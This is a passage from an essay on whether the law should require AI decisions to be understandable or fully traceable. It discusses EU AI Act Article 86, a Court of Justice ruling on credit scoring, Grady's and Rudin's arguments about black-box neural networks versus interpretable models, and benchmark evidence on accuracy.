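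The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Schnurr reads this as a right to an explanation of the system's role, not of its output. That reading works if a loan officer weighed the score against other evidence. But if the lender refuses everyone who scores below 2, the score alone determines the decision, and it is hard to see how the lender could explain the decision's main elements without mentioning A's debts. On either reading, Article 86 fits understandability, because A could receive the full required explanation without seeing a formula.

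Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people similar rights over some automated decisions. Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, according to an argument published by AlgoSoc. It could still help people whom the GDPR leaves out, because those rights concern decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers a final decision that a loan officer made with the help of a score.

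It is also unclear when people can start using the right. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original starting date, 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum does not list the article among the postponed sections of the Act. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III do not apply until December 2027.

### Whether a formula is enough

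The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2023, Gyevnar and colleagues wrote that scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and that no court had settled its scope. The EU's highest court has since ruled on what an applicant like A can demand.

The case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not allow her to understand how her score had come about. But the authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the company had done enough, so she went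 to court again.

This time a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. With all this she could have recomputed her own score and compared it with other people's. The expert was asking for traceability, which the Vienna court believed was necessary to verify what the company said.

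The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025. According to its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Merely handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step in the decision is not enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

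Under this ruling, neither a formula nor a complete trace is enough by itself. If the lender sent applicant A only the seven operations that lead from income and debts to a score of 1, the explanation would be insufficient. A statement that the lender used A's income and debts, and that 10,000 euros more income would have brought approval, comes much closer. Of the texts discussed here, the ruling fits understandability most clearly, and its suggestion about different data closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

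It also rules out some of the explanations that companies might prefer. A SHAP attribution can wrongly indicate whether a change would raise or lower the result, as it did for the applicant with debts of 50,000 euros. A lender that used such a misleading attribution to explain how different data would have changed the result would be giving false information.

A single counterfactual may not be enough either. The court said one could be appropriate, but it required a description of the procedure and principles. Nobody could tell from A's counterfactual how the lender uses income and debts in general.

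It is harder to say what "actually applied" means. A could understand the bank clerk's two conditions, but the swap test showed that the lender's network does not work by checking them. The phrase could refer to the network's real computation, in which case the clerk's rule would not be a lawful explanation, even though it always predicts the decision correctly. It could also refer to how A's data affects the outcome, which the rule explains very well. The second reading fits the purpose of the ruling better, since people need the explanation to understand and challenge a decision. For a large network, however, nobody can derive a rule like the clerk's with certainty, so a lender would have to show that its simplified account is accurate enough.

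The American rule that creditors must disclose their principal reasons also favours understandability, because a creditor can give "your debts are too high for your income" as a reason whatever kind of model produced the score. That reason is less useful to A than a counterfactual, because it leaves out how much lower the debts would have to be.

An applicant who receives only a plain explanation still has to trust that it is true, which was the Vienna court's worry. The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem when it considered trade secrets. A company that thinks the required information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Austrian law in the case had excluded access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this.

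Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work, even if someone claims it is a trade secret. They could ask the lender for the network's weights and have a computer rerun A's application to confirm the score of 1, no matter how large the network is.

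## Whether a traceability requirement would keep neural networks out of high-risk uses

Current EU law fits understandability better than traceability, but a standards body or regulator could still choose traceability, the stricter definition. In 2022, while legislators were debating the AI Act, Patrick Grady warned in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* that requiring interpretable AI would amount to a ban on black boxes. Grady wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that, according to its *About the Center*, promotes policies to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation. The think tank is part of a nonprofit foundation supported by corporations, charities and individuals. His argument isn't wrong just because some of these supporters may have an interest in lighter rules.

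Grady compares a decision tree with a random forest. The tree is used to decide whether to work from home, based on whether it is Friday and whether it is raining. Anyone can see how those two facts lead to a yes or a no, so Grady calls the tree both explainable and interpretable. The random forest combines up to thousands of trees and predicts better than any one of them. People can explain a forest imperfectly, but Grady calls it uninterpretable because no single tree determines its output. Grady puts neural networks in the same category, so "interpretable" here means roughly "traceable".

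Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The law requires high-risk systems to be interpretable.
2. Interpretable means traceable.
3. Deep neural networks are not traceable.
4. So the law bars deep neural networks from high-risk uses.
5. In some of these uses, they perform better than any traceable model.
6. So the law does harm in those uses.

The last step also assumes that the lost performance matters more than what people gain from being able to trace a decision. Grady accepts that this isn't always true. For bank loans, where trust and responsibility are crucial, Grady considers interpretability the most important value. Grady's examples of performance mattering more are a neural network that eases traffic congestion and an emergency service that relies on advanced speech recognition.

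Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) also conclude, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, that nobody could use black boxes for high-risk purposes if the law required people to be able to trace everything a system does with its input. They say this might hold back innovation in fields such as healthcare.

### Whether the ban follows

The argument fails as a prediction about the AI Act because the Act does not equate interpreting an output with tracing it. Bordt and colleagues already read the 2021 draft this way. But Grady's worry would be justified if the European standard on transparency required models that people can work through by hand.

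Whether neural networks count as traceable depends on how strict the rule is. A rule that every step must have a meaning could allow random forests, Grady's example of an uninterpretable model, because each question in each tree makes sense and the output is just a vote or an average. Large neural networks would fail this rule because even circuit tracing explains only some of their steps.

Some neural networks come much closer to passing. An additive model has the form

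$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where each f is a curve that gives the number of points an input contributes at each of its values. The lender's scorecard is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) use a separate small neural network to produce each curve, and a further one for each important pair of inputs. Nobody needs to know what the weights inside these small networks mean, because a graph of each curve shows exactly what it contributes.

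Their model outperformed the alternatives, which included an ordinary neural network, in most comparisons on synthetic and real insurance data. The synthetic data gave the model some advantage, because the researchers had generated it from a formula with the same additive structure as the model.

This structure restricts what a model can represent. In the lender's small neural network, raising someone's debts from 10,000 to 30,000 euros lowers the score by 5 points if they earn 40,000 euros but doesn't change it if they earn 10,000. A single curve for debt can't represent both effects. A term that combines income and debt could, and people could read it from a heatmap, but effects that depend on many inputs at once can't be drawn that way.

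A strict traceability requirement would exclude conventional large neural networks, but not every system built from neural networks. Whether this would do harm depends mostly on how much accuracy would be lost.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability. Grady illustrates this trade-off with a diagram credited to Amazon Web Services. Rudin criticizes a diagram of the same trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because its axes have no units and it wasn't based on data.

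Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if a person meets any of three conditions:

- they are male and aged 18 to 20
- they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences
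- they have more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. People are also less likely to make mistakes when using the short one. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

This is good evidence that courts don't need COMPAS, but weak evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is a black box because its developer keeps it secret, not because it is too complex to understand. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if the company published it.

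In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the most accurate models the team found were simple. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions about it, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

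Finding a good simple model can take a lot of computation. CORELS looks for the list of rules f that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take too long, so it uses mathematical results to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Older methods choose one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. These methods may be partly responsible for the poor reputation of readable models.

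Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist in many fields. When data are limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. The larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular dataset.

Rudin therefore welcomes much of the exclusion of black boxes that Grady treats as a reason to reject the strict definition. Rudin thinks that in most high-stakes decisions people would lose no accuracy without black boxes and could find mistakes that now go unnoticed.

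### Accuracy on tables of data

Loan applications, like most of Rudin's examples, come as tables with a row for each case and a column for each input. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 such datasets. They concluded from 68,500 runs that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

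A larger comparison is less favourable to readable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that best represented real tasks, several of them about credit, and tested 16 models. They ranked the models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference Δ between two ratings gives the expected share of wins for the higher-rated one:

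$$\text{expected share of wins} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

These are the results for four of the models when the researchers had tuned them and combined several versions of each:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Ensemble of decision trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
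| Random forest | Ensemble of decision trees | 1201 | 14.9% |

By the formula, RealMLP should beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 83% of datasets. This supports Grady and is hard to reconcile with the view that the choice of algorithm makes little difference for tables. Some of the lead comes from combining versions of the network, which makes it even harder to follow. With one tuned version of each model, RealMLP would be expected to win on only 66% of datasets, although TabM, another neural network, would still win on 78%.

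But the readable model should also beat the random forest, Grady's example of a superior black box, on about 63% of datasets. The margins are also modest. If error were a simple count of mistakes and the best model made 100, the table's figures would mean about 107 for RealMLP and 117 for the Explainable Boosting Machine. Ten extra mistakes matter if each is a missed cancer, but in lending, being able to find and correct mistakes might well be worth more than avoiding those ten.

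The benchmark doesn't test Rudin's strongest claim either. Erickson and colleagues used each dataset as it was, without creating better inputs, and left out data that changes over time. In New York, most of the improvement came from people who read the model and then fixed the data.

Choosing a readable model takes work too. Billa et al. tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently strong at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best for yes-or-no decisions like the lender's, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance about which to choose. Methods that kept their models small took much longer to train. A lender would have to try several methods before concluding that no readable model was good enough.

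Newer neural models may narrow the gap between interpretable models and black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable, beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched the black boxes on some datasets but fell slightly behind tree ensembles on one.

### Images, speech and text

Grady's premise about performance is much stronger for data that doesn't come in tables. Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound files instead of meaningful quantities such as income. A short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless for finding a tumour, because the tumour can be anywhere in the picture. Large neural networks can transcribe an emergency call or answer questions about a contract, and no one has a formula that can do either and is short enough to work through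 by hand.

Hospitals already use such networks. A radiologist quoted in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* said that Massachusetts General Hospital ran all 50,000 of its yearly screening mammograms through a deep-learning model and gave the results to its radiologists. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a trial by Google and Imperial College London in which a deep network diagnosed breast cancer better than a single doctor and as well as pairs of doctors. Neither example compares a network with a readable model, but hardly any readable models exist for mammograms.

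Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. In one design, researchers add a final layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. The network identifies a clay-colored sparrow by adding up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

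This meets Rudin's definition of interpretability, which varies by field, but wouldn't meet a strict traceability requirement. People can follow the final sum, but the similarities it adds up are computed by ordinary network layers, and nobody can say what each step in those layers means. So for images, Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer holds only under a looser definition of interpretability than the one Grady attacks.

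Grady gives no figures for traffic control or speech recognition. The speech example is still convincing. The traffic example is less so, because traffic counts and signal times can be put in a table, so a readable model might work, though a city would have to test that.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't require AI to be better understood than the treatments they already use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on clinical experience and trials.

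London adds that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false, after many patients had undergone needlessly drastic operations. In London's view, a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would likewise lead to deaths.

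In the pneumonia example, a neural network was the most accurate model, but Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate one that they could inspect and correct. London, unlike most authors, argues that the prediction of lower risk for asthmatic patients was right for people who receive standard care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care most, a question the data could not answer. A readable model might even encourage this mistake, because people who can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk may assume that asthma causes the lower risk.

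In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the claim that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If doctors ignore the black box's diagnoses, its accuracy in tests may not lead to better care.

The comparison with drugs also has a weak point, because a network's accuracy can depend on local details, while aspirin is the same substance in every hospital. Rudin describes a network for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network could do well in one hospital's tests and badly in another's. London recommends testing on data from several places, along with trials against standard care and continued checks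 after the system is in use. That would catch many such faults, but only those that differ between the places tested.

### Whether readable models are easier to game

Grady's other objection is that people can exploit a system more easily if they know how it works. Students might work out what earns high marks from an automated grader. Grady mentions BABEL, a program that generates nonsense essays and has exposed the flaws of such graders. Grady sees the same danger in biometric identification and law enforcement.

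Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, someone who improves their score should also become a better borrower. This is true if applicant A gets the loan by paying off debt, but not if A moves the debt into a relative's name, which would improve the score without changing the risk. Rudin's reply also doesn't help the police, because they can't design a fraud detector that would make criminals benefit society by learning to pass it.

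Still, the risk of gaming is a poor reason to prefer understandability to traceability. To game a system, people need to predict how it will respond, and understandability is defined as the ability to make such predictions. The counterfactual explanation that A would need to reduce debts by 3,333 euros is as useful to a cheat as the formula. Traceability could even be safer, since an auditor can trace a model without making it public. BABEL is a reason to inspect graders, because a grader that gives good marks to nonsense is measuring the wrong thing.

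### Explanations chosen by an interested party

If high-risk systems do not have to be traceable, Grady would have providers say how people can explain them, but would not prescribe a method. Bordt and colleagues object that this gives the provider too much freedom. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has no reason to choose an explanation that would help the applicant contest the decision.

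Whoever explains a decision has many explanations to choose from. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues used a common type of black box and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The available explanations also depend on the model. When two models made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one also worked for the other.

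SHAP, the method that divides a score among the inputs, gives a provider similar freedom, because the result depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Applicant A scores 1 on the lender's network. Here are two possible comparisons, both with successful applicants who score 8:

| Comparison applicant | A's income contributes | A's debts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Income 50,000 euros, debts 10,000 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
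| Income 80,000 euros, debts 20,000 | −4 | −3 |

The lender can say that the main reason for the refusal was A's debts if it uses the first comparison, or A's income if it uses the second. Both calculations are correct. The lender would have the same choice if it used SHAP on the scorecard, but A's adviser could then ask for the scorecard's one-line formula and ignore the attribution. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to inherently interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

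Grady concedes this weakness, accepting that different methods give different explanations, that the provider chooses the method, and that every high-risk system on the Act's list could operate in an adversarial setting. This damages Grady's case, because the proposed alternative to traceability then has the same flaw in all the uses it is meant for. Something other than the provider's own explanations has to protect the people affected, though it doesn't follow that the law should require traceability.

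### Between a ban and no rule

One compromise is to make the requirement depend on the use. Grady would require interpretability only for uses where it matters more than safety or accuracy, such as bank loans. Applicant A would therefore get a readable model under both Grady's rule and Rudin's. Deciding which uses qualify is difficult, and providers will usually know the most about accuracy and gain the most from a lenient decision.

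Rudin's proposals shift that burden. Under one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under a weaker one, organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. Neither would ban neural networks outright. A hospital could keep its mammogram network if no interpretable model performed as well. A lender that wanted to use a black box would at least have to test interpretable models.

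A regulator would need to define "equally well." If any improvement counted, the results from Erickson and colleagues suggest that a black box would often qualify by a small margin. The regulator could instead set how much extra accuracy justifies losing a readable model, and require a larger gain for lending than for cancer screening. It would also need someone independent to compare the models. Rudin notes that researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly, and a company selling a black box would have even more reason to do so.

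Another compromise is to require tested performance instead of a trace. London would limit each medical system to the tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Aviation's "learning assurance" is similar. Bordt and colleagues propose that outside examiners ignore the provider's explanations and run the system on cases they choose themselves, for example to check whether it treats men and women differently. They admit that researchers don't yet know how much an examiner could establish this way.

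Testing works best when people eventually learn the right answer. A hospital can compare a network's reading of a mammogram with later scans and biopsies, and in the meantime a radiologist can look at the same image. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but never whether A, whom it refused, would have repaid. If its network wrongly refuses everyone like A, the repayment records won't show the error, and someone would have to find it by reading the model or by lending to people the network had refused.
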